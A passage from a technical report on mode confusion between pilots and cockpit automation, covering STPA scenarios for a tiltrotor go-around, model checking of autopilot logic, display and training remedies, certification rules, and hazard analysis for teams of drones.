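| Moment | What the autopylon is doing | What the pilot believes | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
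| The aircraft slows down to land. | It is engaged and tilting the pylons up. | The autopylon is engaged, which is true. | None |
| The aircraft reaches a hover. | It disengages, as designed. | The autopylon is still engaged. | FCC-UCA-3: The computer disengages the autopylon before the aircraft has landed. |
| The pilot starts a go-around. | It is off, and the pylons are upright. | The autopylon will tilt the pylons forward. | PI-UCA-1: The pilot does not engage the autopylon when a landing has become unachievable. |
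| The go-around continues. | It is still off. | The pylons are tilting forward, so she does not need to move them. | PI-UCA-16: The pilot stops giving pylon commands after the autopylon has disengaged. |
| The pilot adjusts the thrust. | It is still off, and the aircraft is in helicopter mode. | Thrust now controls airspeed. | PI-UCA-9: The pilot changes thrust to control airspeed in helicopter mode. |

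Every part of the aircraft is working as designed, but the pilot wrongly believes that the autopylon is still engaged, and her other false beliefs follow from this one. If she adds thrust to speed up, the aircraft will mainly climb, perhaps towards other traffic. If she then reduces thrust to slow down, it will sink while still close to the ground. Basnight links the scenario to the hazards of insufficient lift and too little distance from other objects.

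Basnight suggests that a pilot could become confused in this way when she is very busy or her plans change suddenly. France and Thomas's questions add detail to this explanation. The pilot chooses not to engage the autopylon because she thinks it is already on. She may know the rule for disengagement but not have noticed that the aircraft had met it, and so have a false belief about the system's state. Or she may think that the autopylon stays on until the wheels touch the ground, which would be a false belief about its behaviour.

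The pylons' movement would do little to correct her. They normally stop when they are upright, so they look the same whether the autopylon has switched itself off or has finished moving them. The first physical sign of trouble comes during the go-around, when the pylon angle stays near 90 degrees and the aircraft climbs more than it accelerates. By then, the pilot is already using the thrust lever wrongly. An alert at the start of the go-around that the autopylon was off would reach her earlier. If she started the go-around by pressing a button, the computer would have all the information it needed to trigger the alert.

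Basnight puts this scenario in the controller behaviour class because the cockpit display correctly showed that the autopylon was off. But a correct display can still be inadequate. Pilots often miss annunciated mode changes, and Thomas counts it as a feedback problem when information is in a form that the controller cannot use. Another analyst could therefore reasonably put the scenario in the feedback class and concentrate on the display rather than the pilot's beliefs. The disagreement does little harm if both analysts fill in all four templates, since both will then consider each explanation.

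### Where scenario writing goes wrong

An analyst can always think of another reason why a pilot might do something, so it is hard to know when to stop. Stoll applied France and Thomas's extension to the safety pilot of an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft, and the scenarios for just six unsafe control actions fill an appendix of about 20 pages. Basnight was much more selective and wrote seven scenarios, which involve 16 of her 29 unsafe control actions. None of the seven belongs to the control path or process behaviour classes, although a command that is lost on the way could easily leave a pilot with a false belief about the mode.

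Thomas proposes checking the broad scenarios for gaps and refining only those that the engineers cannot solve as they stand. Basnight's 29 unsafe control actions would give 29 × 4 = 116 broad scenarios, a large but finite number. The weakness of this rule is that almost any scenario about a pilot seems solved once someone writes "train the pilot". A better test is whether the solution would work for every cause the scenario might have. For the go-around, training pilots in the disengagement rule would help those who did not know it, but not those who knew it and failed to notice that the autopilot had switched off.

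The quality of the scenarios also depends on how much the analyst knows about people. Harrington writes that engineers often think they can spot flaws in how people and machines interact simply because they are human themselves, but that experience has shown otherwise. Few engineers have studied human factors, and by her count only 15 US universities have undergraduate programmes registered with the field's main professional society. According to a presentation from AVIATE (2024), an aviation centre at the University of Illinois, human factors specialists concentrate on what happens from the screen outwards, and hardware and software engineers on what happens from the screen inwards. Mode confusion involves both sides of the screen, so each group can easily leave it to the other.

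Harrington's solution is a set of scenario templates and prompts, based on human factors research, for analysts with little training in the field. She builds on France's work and extends it from operators to managers and organisations. She demonstrates the prompts on the US system for overseeing home medical tests, but this is not very strong evidence that they work for beginners, because she has a degree in engineering psychology. A more convincing trial would give the same design to two groups of engineers, only one of which had the prompts.

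France intended their model partly as a framework for discussion between engineers and human factors experts. Thomas advises analysts to take unanswered questions to specialists, who do not need to know STPA. Consulting specialists is probably safer than relying on prompts alone, but the analyst still has to recognise which questions to ask.

Some scenarios are too vague to test. In the engine failure scenario, Basnight attributes the pilot's ignorance of the emergency mode to inadequate feedback, an incorrect mental model or an excessive workload. Almost any simulator result would fit one of these causes, and each cause calls for a different change to the aircraft or the training. Her headwind scenario leaves the wind speed "TBD", so engineers cannot yet check whether the scenario would happen.

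Thomas's templates help with this because they require the analyst to state what the feedback showed and what the controller did. Thomas also wants analysts to record their assumptions and link every recommendation to the scenario behind it. These records would give researchers something definite to test, though they would not prove that a pilot would behave as the scenario describes.

Once engineers have a simulator, they could test the go-around scenario by asking pilots to abandon a landing from the hover. The autopylon would disengage at the hover for half of the pilots and stay on for the rest. If the scenario is right, some pilots in the first group would leave the pylons upright and use thrust to control their speed. The engineers could pause the simulator and ask those pilots whether the autopylon was on and what would make it disengage. The answers would help separate pilots who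 had missed the change from those who had never understood the rule. If every pilot in the first group promptly re-engaged the autopylon, the engineers would have reason to lower the scenario's priority, though they would want to repeat the test with busier crews before dropping it.

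## Checking the automation's logic with formal models

A simulator trial covers only the event sequences that somebody decides to fly, and STPA tables cover only the contexts that the analyst thinks of. If engineers write the mode logic as a state machine, a computer can try every sequence.

A state machine consists of a set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. An input can be a button press or an event, such as the aircraft nearing its target altitude. Writing a state machine takes much more work than drawing a control structure, so it makes most sense when the automation changes modes by itself or when the effect of a command depends on several modes at once.

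Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, studied a representative specification of a flight guidance system, the component that calculates pitch and roll commands. They wanted to list every way into roll mode, a default mode that becomes active when another mode ends. They started with 19 known ways and used proof-checking software to try to prove that there were no others. The proof failed and revealed two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had not thought of them.

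### Design features that invite mode confusion

An analyst searching a state machine needs to know what to look for. In 1997, Leveson and colleagues drew on Sarter and Woods's studies to identify six kinds of design feature that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez and colleagues list them, and the accidents at Columbia, Nagoya and New River involved several:

- Ambiguous interfaces: an input or display means different things in different modes. In some word processors, a user who thinks she is inserting text may be in command mode, where the computer treats her typing as commands.
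- Inconsistent behaviour: similar situations require different responses. In the flight management system that Rodriguez and colleagues modelled, "add drag" tells the pilot to use the speed brakes, but "reduce drag" requires no action.
- Indirect mode changes: the MD-88's autopilot made one when it entered altitude capture.
- Operator authority limits: the automation restricts what the operator can do. At Nagoya, pushing the control column could not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode.
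- Unintended side effects: an action does more than the operator intended. The V-22's reset button also disturbed the rotors' thrust.
- Lack of appropriate feedback: the operator cannot see what she needs to know. When the Learjet's reversers closed at Columbia, the only lasting sign was that their lights were out.

A feature on this list is not necessarily a fault. Joshi and colleagues point out that designers cannot remove every indirect mode change without losing the benefits of automation. Some side effects are convenient, such as turning a system on when the pilot selects one of its functions. Pilots and human factors specialists still have to judge each case.

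### The MD-11 specification

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these features in vertical flight control logic based on the MD-11's. They wrote the logic in SpecTRM-RL, a language that Leveson's group designed for engineers with little training in formal methods. A SpecTRM-RL model describes how a system's outputs depend on its inputs and leaves out the internal design.

The language expresses conditions in AND/OR tables. This one, slightly reworded, shows when the system uses the climb target as the aircraft's target altitude:

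| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure is "airmass ascent" | T | T | * | * |
| The procedure is "climb intermediate level" | * | * | T | T |
| The aircraft is in the takeoff phase | T | * | T | * |
| The aircraft is in the climb phase | * | T | * | T |

T means the condition must be true, and an asterisk means it does not matter. The table is true if every T in at least one column is satisfied.

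A team of students with no experience with the language or the aircraft's flight management system spent about eight person-months building the model. The tables were easy to read one at a time, but Rodriguez and colleagues found it "challenging, if not impossible" to keep an accurate picture of the whole system in mind.

They compared the specification with a model of the pilot's tasks and expectations based on the MD-11 pilot's guide. Besides the inconsistent drag messages and the overspeed mode that the annunciator did not show, they found a disagreement about early descents. According to the guide, the vertical profile disengages as soon as the pilot selects a lower altitude and a vertical speed, but the specification required it to be engaged for the early descent procedure. They also found control modes that no display showed, though a pilot does not need to know about all of them.

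People found these problems by comparing the models. Rodriguez and colleagues also outlined algorithms to search the specification automatically, but reported no results from running them. Because of the invented details, the findings do not apply to the real MD-11. The study is better evidence for writing down both the automation's behaviour and the pilot's expectations than for automatic searching.

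### Running the autopilot and the mental model together

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses a program called a model checker to compare the automation with the pilot's mental model of it. The analyst writes a state machine for each. The model checker then gives both machines the same inputs and searches for any sequence after which they disagree.

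The MD-88 incident, in which the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet after the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, is simple enough to work through by hand. In a version by Rushby and colleagues, the autopilot has four states:

- No capture: nothing will stop the climb. Pressing the altitude button arms a capture.
- Armed: the autopilot will level off at the chosen altitude. Selecting vertical speed does not change this. When the aircraft nears the altitude, the autopilot starts capturing.
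- Capturing: the autopilot is levelling off. If the pilot selects vertical speed, it returns to no capture.
- Holding: the aircraft is level. The autopilot enters this state when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot presses the altitude hold button.

The pilot's mental model has only three states: no capture, capture on, and holding. She believes a capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude, unless she cancels it. In her model, neither nearing the altitude nor selecting vertical speed changes the state.

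A mental model can leave out details and still be good enough. "Capture on" is a correct belief whether the autopilot is armed or capturing. If *s* is the autopilot's state, *m* is the pilot's belief, and *h*(*s*) is the belief that would be correct in that state, the model checker tests whether *m* = *h*(*s*) in every combination the two machines can reach. This sequence breaks the rule:

| Event | Autopilot, *s* | Pilot's belief, *m* | Correct belief, *h*(*s*) |
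|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No capture | No capture | No capture |
| The pilot presses the altitude button | Armed | Capture on | Capture on |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Capturing | Capture on | Capture on |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | No capture | Capture on | No capture |

The two machines disagree after the last input. The model checker finds this disagreement by trying every input from every combination it reaches. The machines agree in only four combinations: the first three in the table and the one in which both are holding. The tool Rushby used found the sequence in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s PC.

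Leveson and Everett Palmer of NASA had already found this flaw by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the model checker found a new disagreement. Pressing the altitude hold button now cancelled the capture, but the pilot expected it to remain armed. He corrected this and found another. If the pilot pressed the altitude button again during a capture, she would think she had cancelled it, but the aircraft would continue to level off.

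Rushby resolved the last problem by making both machines ignore the altitude button during a capture, and the model checker found no more disagreements. But this solution assumes that the pilot knows when the autopilot is capturing, a detail her mental model was supposed to leave out. Rushby also says he does not know whether his model matches the real autopilot.

He then made the pilot forgetful by letting her belief about the capture flip at any moment. When he added a light that showed whether a capture was armed and had her check it before every action, the machines always agreed after she acted.

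This result offers limited reassurance because real pilots often miss changes on their displays. Rushby also considered agreement important only after the pilot acts. His check would therefore not count an error of omission as a problem, such as when a pilot wrongly believes that a capture is armed, does nothing, and flies through her target altitude.

### Does the display show enough?

A pilot with a correct mental model can still be surprised if the display leaves out something she needs to know. Asaf Degani, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied this problem in cars and aircraft. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how he set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy highway. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60. After about ten miles, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off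 the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing. At just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was waiting to resume a set speed. Even a driver who knew exactly how the system worked could not tell from the controls what would happen when he released the pedal. He had to remember whether he had set a speed, and Andre and Degani argue that a good display should make this unnecessary.

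In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) found a similar problem in a modern airliner's autopilot. They worked out its mode logic from extensive simulator flights. If the pilot changes the target altitude during a capture, the result depends on the altitude at which the capture began. Suppose a climbing aircraft starts its capture at 26,400 feet and has reached 26,700. If the pilot now sets 26,500, the autopilot will capture it, but if she sets 26,300, the autopilot will ignore the new altitude and keep climbing without a limit.

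No display showed the altitude at which the capture had begun. The training manual also wrongly implied that any setting the aircraft had already passed would cancel the capture. Correcting the manual would not have been enough, because the pilot would still have needed to know the starting altitude.

In an incident report that Degani and colleagues quote, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet was told to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already begun its capture when the first officer entered the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice, until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet.

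Degani and colleagues look for such problems systematically by running the autopilot's state machine alongside a model of what the pilot knows and can see. If the same visible event can lead to two modes that differ in a way that matters for the task, the pilot cannot predict which will follow. They also outline a way to find the least information a display needs. The designer groups states together, then splits a group only where pressing the same button could be safe in one state and dangerous in another. In their example of a machine with three safe states and one dangerous one, the display only has to distinguish one of the safe states from the other two.

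Joshi and colleagues looked for hidden modes in their flight guidance system by asking whether a pilot could predict the effect of each button. When a pilot presses the flight director switch, the mode annunciations may go off or stay on, depending partly on the other pilot's flight director. The pilot can check that flight director only by looking at the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues doubted this would cause much confusion, but the example shows that the method can find small gaps in the feedback.

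In a later study, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to a specification for a system used by drivers. They found 23 transitions with more than one possible result, which they traced to three major ambiguities. In another check, they found 52 transitions with problems in the information the interface gave the driver.

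### What the checks can prove

If a model checker finds no disagreement between a model of the automation and a mental model, it has proved that no sequence of the modelled inputs can make the two disagree. Engineers would still have to show that the real software follows the model of the automation.

The result also depends on the mental model the analyst chose. In the three-state version, pressing altitude hold takes both machines to holding, so the model checker would not have reported the first problem with Leveson and Palmer's repair. Rushby found that problem because the capture stays armed in the mental model he used. He suggests taking mental models from training materials or human factors specialists, but experiments on pilots' understanding of the automation have shown that real pilots may believe something else. The method also does not cover a pilot who is too busy to think about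 the mode or who recalls the wrong mental model.

Large systems are hard to search because each added on-off condition doubles the number of possible states. Adding ten such conditions to the tiltrotor's 27 mode combinations gives 27 × 2¹⁰, or about 28,000 states. Adding 30 gives about 29 billion. Rushby wrote that tools could routinely search tens of millions of states one by one, and often vastly more by handling them in groups. Theorem provers, which Joshi and colleagues also used, avoid this limit but require more expertise.

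Analysts limit the number of states by simplifying the model. Rushby replaced exact altitudes with two events, nearing the target and reaching it. His model allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching the altitude before nearing it. This can cause false alarms, but it will not hide a disagreement of the kind he was looking for. Leaving out something that affects the modes is riskier. Rushby's model has no altitude dial, so it could not have revealed the problem Degani and colleagues found, which occurs when a pilot turns the dial during a capture.

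*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking's exhaustive search with a simulation that can represent both continuous motion and sudden mode changes. This could restore some of the detail a model checker has to leave out.

STPA can help decide which disagreements are worth searching for. Bishop and colleagues use it to look for inaccurate mental models by hand, and an analyst could give the results to a model checker. For the tiltrotor's go-around, the analyst could search for every sequence of events that ends with the autopylon off, the pylons upright and the pilot believing that the autopylon is on. Basnight thought of one such sequence, in which the autopylon disengages at the hover. The model checker would find any others that the modelled logic allows. But it needs written mode logic to search,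 and a controller trained on data may not have any.

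## Turning scenarios into design, displays and training

Engineers can respond to a scenario in several ways, some much more reliable than others. The best is to change the design so that the hazard cannot arise. If that is impractical, they can limit what the aircraft does so that a mistake has limited effects. Better feedback ranks third because it helps only if the pilot notices and understands it. Training and written warnings rank last because they rely on the pilot remembering the right fact at the right moment. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses a similar order.

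Hazards are easiest and cheapest to remove while the design is still a concept, as Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues (2019) point out in *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems Through STPA*, which describes a trial of the method at the manufacturer Embraer. Late in a project, engineers may be able to change only the displays and training.

### Four remedies for the go-around

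In Basnight's go-around scenario, the autopylon disengages when the tiltrotor reaches a hover. The pilot thinks it is still on, leaves the pylons upright and uses the thrust lever as if the aircraft were converting to aeroplane mode. The first three remedies here come from the table of design recommendations at the end of Basnight's analysis. The fourth is the obvious training measure.

| Choice | Remedy for the go-around | What could still go wrong |
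|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The autopylon stays engaged until the pilot turns it off or the wheels touch the ground. | In a strong headwind, an autopylon that is still engaged could tilt the pylons during a hover. |
| Constrain the behaviour | The computer corrects the pylon angle whenever the airspeed requires it, even with the autopylon off. | The aircraft may climb into traffic or sink before it reaches that airspeed. |
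| Improve feedback | A cue tells the pilot when the autopylon arms, engages or disengages. | A busy pilot may miss the cue. |
| Train or warn | Pilots learn when the autopylon disengages and practise checking it. | A pilot who knows the rule may not notice that the aircraft has met it. |

The first remedy removes the indirect mode change that causes this scenario, though the aircraft could still lose lift for other reasons. Basnight offers the two versions as alternatives, and each has a weakness. If the autopylon disengages when the wheels touch the ground, a pilot who bounces and then goes around could face the same problem. The design would also depend on weight-on-wheels switches, which misled the computers in the Learjet and Tupolev accidents. If only the pilot can disengage the autopylon, it will stay on in every hover, and the headwind scenario becomes more likely. Engineers who chose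 this version would also need to follow another of Basnight's recommendations and have the computer combine several sources of wind data.

Better feedback would probably help less than the table suggests, because in Basnight's scenario the cockpit already shows whether the autopylon is engaged. She also recommends a special cue when the pylons begin to move after a long time in one position. The pylons would not move during this go-around, so the pilot would have to notice that the cue was missing.

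Seven of Basnight's 13 recommendations are mainly about what the pilot sees or hears, and none is about training, which she mentions only in the text. Some of the recommendations are alternatives, and she doesn't choose between them. After an engine failure, for example, the pilot could switch on the emergency power mode, or the computer could do it and alert the pilot. Pilots who switch the mode on themselves will know that it is on, but they will have to do it just after losing an engine, when they are busiest.

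A V-22 accident in Morocco in April 2012 is a good argument for putting warnings last. According to Basnight's CAST analysis, the crew lifted off and turned in the hover to avoid flying over people and vehicles. The turn put the wind behind the aircraft. The crew then began to tilt the rotors forward, and the nose dropped. The pilot at the controls pulled the stick fully back, but the nose kept dropping. Tilting the rotors back up could have helped, but the crew said they did not know this.

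The manual briefly warned about tailwinds. It also told pilots to hold the nose up with the stick, without explaining that this might not work in a tailwind. The aircraft's commander had made the same kind of takeoff with a tailwind several times without trouble, which probably made the warning less convincing. After the accident, the designers changed the control laws so that moving the stick at low speed would also tilt the rotors.

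### Deciding who does what

Many of these problems begin when designers divide the work between the pilot and the computer. In the 2025 NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues warn that designers can easily give the machine everything it does well, leaving the pilot with too little awareness of the situation to do her own tasks or to intervene.

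Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025), in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, first used STPA to derive the control responsibilities needed to fly an advanced rotorcraft concept safely. They then compared ways of assigning those responsibilities to the pilot or the automation, looking for the benefits and trade-offs of each for safety and human factors.

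Poh (2025), in *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, illustrates such a comparison with the problem of preventing collisions between air taxis. In one STPA scenario, air traffic management learns of a possible collision but is too busy with others to deal with it. He derived five responsibilities from scenarios like this. He left four of them with air traffic management and considered either leaving the fifth, preventing conflicts, there too or giving it to the aircraft.

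Poh then analyzed both options with STPA, pooled the scenarios and marked which could occur under each option. Only scenarios that can occur under one option but not the other help a designer choose, because they reveal trade-offs. The options differed, for instance, in how quickly someone could respond in crowded airspace and in how much damage a communication error could do. Poh found 19 benefits and trade-offs, compared with nine in two earlier papers. Five of the 19 concerned feedback and outside information, which the earlier papers had not covered. This suggests the method is thorough, though a longer list does not necessarily lead to a better choice.

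The tiltrotor's pylons can serve as a small example. Suppose the responsibility is to match the pylon angle to the aircraft's speed, and the designers are considering three ways to allot it:

| Scenario | Pilot always does it | Computer always does it | Computer does it except in the hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy pilot forgets to move the pylons. | Yes | No | Yes, after a hover |
| The computer mistakes a headwind for forward flight. | No | Yes | No, if it can recognise a hover |
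| The pilot wrongly thinks the computer is moving the pylons. | No | Only if the automation has failed | Yes |

Dividing the responsibility by phase of flight makes the third scenario possible even when everything works. Giving the whole job to the computer leaves the headwind problem, but engineers can at least try to solve that with better sensors.

### Limits on the pilot's authority

Airliner manufacturers have long disagreed about whether a computer should be able to block a pilot's command. Since the A320, Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have had envelope protection with hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from stalling or banking beyond a fixed angle, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

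With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without worrying about a stall. The argument for letting her override those limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that she is legally responsible for the flight. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett explains that, under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for a safe outcome.

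The 2009 ditching of an A320 in the Hudson River gives some support to each side. The NTSB credited the captain's decision to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, with keeping the stall protection working. He flew the last part of the approach slowly and did not stall. But the same software weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water, and the NTSB wanted pilots to learn that this could happen.

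Other evidence for pilot authority comes from the Flight Deck Automation Working Group. Neogi and colleagues report that the group looked at major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no applicable checklist or procedure. Those crews needed the freedom to improvise. However, the sample includes only successes, so it cannot show how often pilots with the same freedom made matters worse.

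Software can also block a command for reasons unrelated to the flight envelope. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an A320 whose thrust reversers would not open on landing. To confirm that the aircraft was on the ground, the software checked for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The pilots could not override it. The reversers opened nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire.

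For mode confusion, the main difficulty with hard limits is that they may not apply in every mode. On Air France flight 447, the computers switched to a control law without stall protection after the airspeed readings became unreliable. Pilots may also believe in limits that do not exist. Basnight found that the V-22 crew in Morocco believed fly-by-wire would keep them within the aircraft's capabilities. In fact, it limited the demand for engine power but allowed pitch and roll beyond the limits.

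Testing both kinds of envelope-protection limit in the same simulator would be fairer than comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates. The test would give pilots emergencies that the designers had foreseen and others they had not, including some in which the protection had switched off automatically. Accident rates would not settle the argument, because the manufacturers' fleets also differ in age, operators and much else.

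In another approach, studied in helicopters, the automation shows the pilot the limits on her flight and leaves the decision to her. Friesen (2022) describes displays that show physical constraints, such as terrain, and procedural ones, such as a minimum altitude. In *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters*, Friesen concludes that supporting the pilot mainly with information, instead of decisions, increases both her workload and her ability to cope with unexpected events.

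The extra workload may sometimes be small. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) found that pilots in simulated cruise flight reacted significantly faster with the automatic thrust off than with everything automated, without a significant rise in mental workload. Recordings of their brain activity also suggested that they were less drowsy. But the result might be different during arrival and approach, when pilots are busier than in cruise.

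### How well the usual remedies work

The surest way to prevent mode confusion is to remove a mode, or an automatic change between modes, so that the pilot has less to misunderstand. But a fix can introduce a new problem, as the one proposed for the MD-88 autopilot did, so engineers need to repeat the analysis after every change to the logic.

Making the annunciator more conspicuous has helped only a little, since pilots often miss mode changes even when the display draws a box around them. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that predict what the aircraft will do. In many of the incidents they studied, the automation was doing what the pilots had programmed it to do, so a display showing the programmed and predicted paths might have revealed the mistake earlier.

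In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, NASA researchers Feary and colleagues (1998) tested training and a new display with three groups of airline pilots, who flew a complete simulated flight. One group was first trained in the logic of vertical guidance. Another received the same training and also had an annunciator that described the aircraft's behaviour, such as a late descent, instead of naming control modes. The third group had neither. Training improved the pilots' performance, and adding the new display improved it further. No group had the display without the training, so the experiment could not show how useful the display would be alone.

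Trippe and Mauro propose similar training. For each mode, pilots would learn what it controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it does when it reaches those targets. They would also practise finding this information in flight. Trippe and Mauro did not test this training. However, in 110 of the 200 cases where they could compare the level of automation before and after a surprise, pilots used automation to recover. This suggests training could teach pilots that they do not always need to switch everything off, though doing so may be wise when they cannot work out what the automation is doing.

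Pilots can also announce mode changes, which gives the other pilot a chance to object and sets a specific time to check the annunciator. If the trainee on Asiana flight 214 had announced flight level change mode, the instructor might have remembered that the altitude window was set to 3,000 feet. But pilots can announce only the changes they notice, so the practice protects less against indirect mode changes.

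Neogi and colleagues explain why a crew might need a rule for this. A pilot who delays flying the aircraft soon sees the consequences, but usually nothing happens if she skips a check. They describe a simulated day of drone deliveries in which one vehicle had a weak battery. The researchers varied who had which information and when monitoring occurred. No arrangement led to perfect detection of the problem, and monitoring added to everyone's workload.

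Some of the best remedies may be outside the cockpit. Because many errors follow an instruction from air traffic control, Trippe and Mauro suggest redesigning arrival and approach procedures so that crews receive fewer unexpected instructions.

### What regulators require

The US and European rules for flight guidance systems on large aeroplanes, both numbered 25.1329, are almost the same. They require manufacturers to design controls, indications and alerts to minimise crew errors and confusion. The cockpit must show the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes. A switch position does not count as an indication, because the mode can change without the switch moving. Each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning if the autopilot disengages, and a caution if the automatic thrust does.

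The rules also address some of the dangers seen in earlier accidents. If a pilot overrides the autopilot by applying force to the controls, as happened at Nagoya, the autopilot must not create a hazard. While the flight guidance system is in use, the aircraft must have a means of avoiding speeds too far outside the normal range. The current US wording dates from 2006, about a decade after the 777 entered service.

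A separate rule, 25.1302, covers cockpit equipment in general. Europe adopted its version in 2007 and the United States in 2013. As Neogi and colleagues summarize the US rule, the equipment's behavior must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew intervene in a way suited to the task. As far as practicable, the design must also let a skilled crew manage foreseeable errors.

These rules are much more specific about displaying a mode than about making its consequences clear. The Asiana crew's annunciator correctly showed HOLD. A required caution on autothrottle disengagement would not have helped, because the autothrottle had changed mode without disengaging. An engineer could argue that HOLD was not "predictable and unambiguous" once the autopilot was off, but the regulator would have to judge that argument from evidence about how pilots understand the mode. Safety assessment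 has separate rules, which concentrate on failures.

### New controls in electric aircraft

Companies are developing electric aircraft that take off vertically, many as air taxis with one pilot or none. Neogi and colleagues note that in all the proposed designs, the pilot's controls act through a computer. The computer can therefore make the same control movement do different things at different speeds.

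They compare three control schemes. In the conventional one, moving the control sideways commands a sideways speed near the hover, a bank angle at higher speeds and a rate of roll at higher speeds still. Suppose a pilot holds the control slightly to the right. If it commands a bank angle, the aircraft will settle into a steady bank, but if it commands a rate of roll, the aircraft will keep rolling until she centres the control. A pilot who has lost track of what the control is commanding could easily bank too far.

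A scheme called Unified also changes what some controls do as the aircraft speeds up. In the third scheme, EZ Fly, each control does the same thing at every speed, which removes this source of mode confusion as long as the computer can keep it that way. If a failure forces the computer to use simpler control laws, the controls may suddenly work in ways the pilot has never had to think about.

Earlier studies found that these aircraft could be difficult to control while shifting from wing lift to rotor lift, so engineers proposed an automatic hover mode. It might engage by itself below a certain ground speed, command a steady deceleration, or slow the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point. Neogi and colleagues warn that some versions could reduce the pilot's situational awareness and require her to check the displays often. A mode that engages by itself would be another indirect mode change,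 occurring when she is close to the ground and probably looking outside. If she is flying alone, no colleague will hear her announce the change or notice that she has missed it.

The existing rules treat the aircraft as a tool that a pilot is responsible for using safely. Neogi and colleagues expect designers of the new aircraft to need new experiments on how crews respond, because they cannot rely on long experience with conventional cockpits. They also question whether a pilot can always be the safeguard. If the computer that balances eight rotors fails, the pilot may be unable to do anything. Even with a less severe fault, designers should not rely on her unless she would have enough time, awareness and practice to respond.

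## Extending the analysis to teams of people and autonomous aircraft

Air forces want pilots to lead teams of autonomous aircraft, and drone operators to supervise several drones at once. Each member of such a team can choose its own actions, so choices that would each be harmless alone can combine to create a hazard.

Suppose a pilot and two autonomous drones are looking for a missing boat in a northern and a southern stretch of sea. It does no harm for the first drone to skip the south as long as the pilot or the other drone searches it. If all three leave the south to someone else, the people on the boat may die. Commands can also conflict. When two aircraft approach each other at the same height, one can safely climb if the other descends, but if both climb, they may still collide.

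An analyst using basic STPA takes one controller's command at a time and asks when it would be unsafe. She can find the neglected southern area this way if she thinks of the context "when neither of the others is searching it". Basnight found a similar case in the tiltrotor, where neither pilot tilted the pylons because both thought the computer was doing it. But the basic method doesn't require her to go through what everyone else might be doing at the time. Two extensions, Kip Johnson's STPA-Coordination and Andrew Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming, add this step. Both began as doctoral theses that Leveson supervised at MIT.

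### One operator and several drones

Basic STPA can still reveal a good deal about a team with a simple chain of command. In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied it to a simplified model of one person supervising a fleet of drones. In earlier studies that they cite, an operator could control only four or five drones directly but could supervise about 12. The supervisor gives the mission's goals to a computer called the fleet controller, which plans each drone's actions. She then approves or denies the plan instead of steering the drones herself.

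The command "approve" has no duration, so only three kinds of unsafe control action apply. The operator may fail to approve a plan that meets the mission's objectives, approve one that does not, or approve a good plan so late that it is out of date.

Johnson and colleagues give several explanations for a late approval. A plan that was not urgent when the fleet controller sent it may become urgent as the situation changes, with nothing to alert the operator. Or the fleet controller may revise the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking a version in time to approve it, as would happen if she needed 40 seconds to check each one and a new one arrived every 30. A plan can also go out of date after she approves it, perhaps because she approved it far in advance or because interference delayed the command on its way to the drones.

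These problems are hard to solve separately. Freezing the plan while the operator checks it would stop the constant revisions, but the plan might go out of date before she approved it. Johnson and colleagues recommend an alert when a task becomes urgent and require that constant updates never exclude the operator, but they leave the details to the designers.

The full analysis contains 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One of the questions is who must check that a plan is still appropriate between its approval and its execution. If nobody settles this, the operator may expect the fleet controller to check, while the controller's programmers expected the operator to do it. Because the model is general enough to fit many kinds of fleet, it cannot show how often a real operator would approve a plan too late.

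*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) uses the endlessly revised plan as an example of what STPA can find. It argues that analysts need more guidance when controllers work together in more complicated ways, such as exchanging roles or taking over each other's tasks.

### STPA-Coordination

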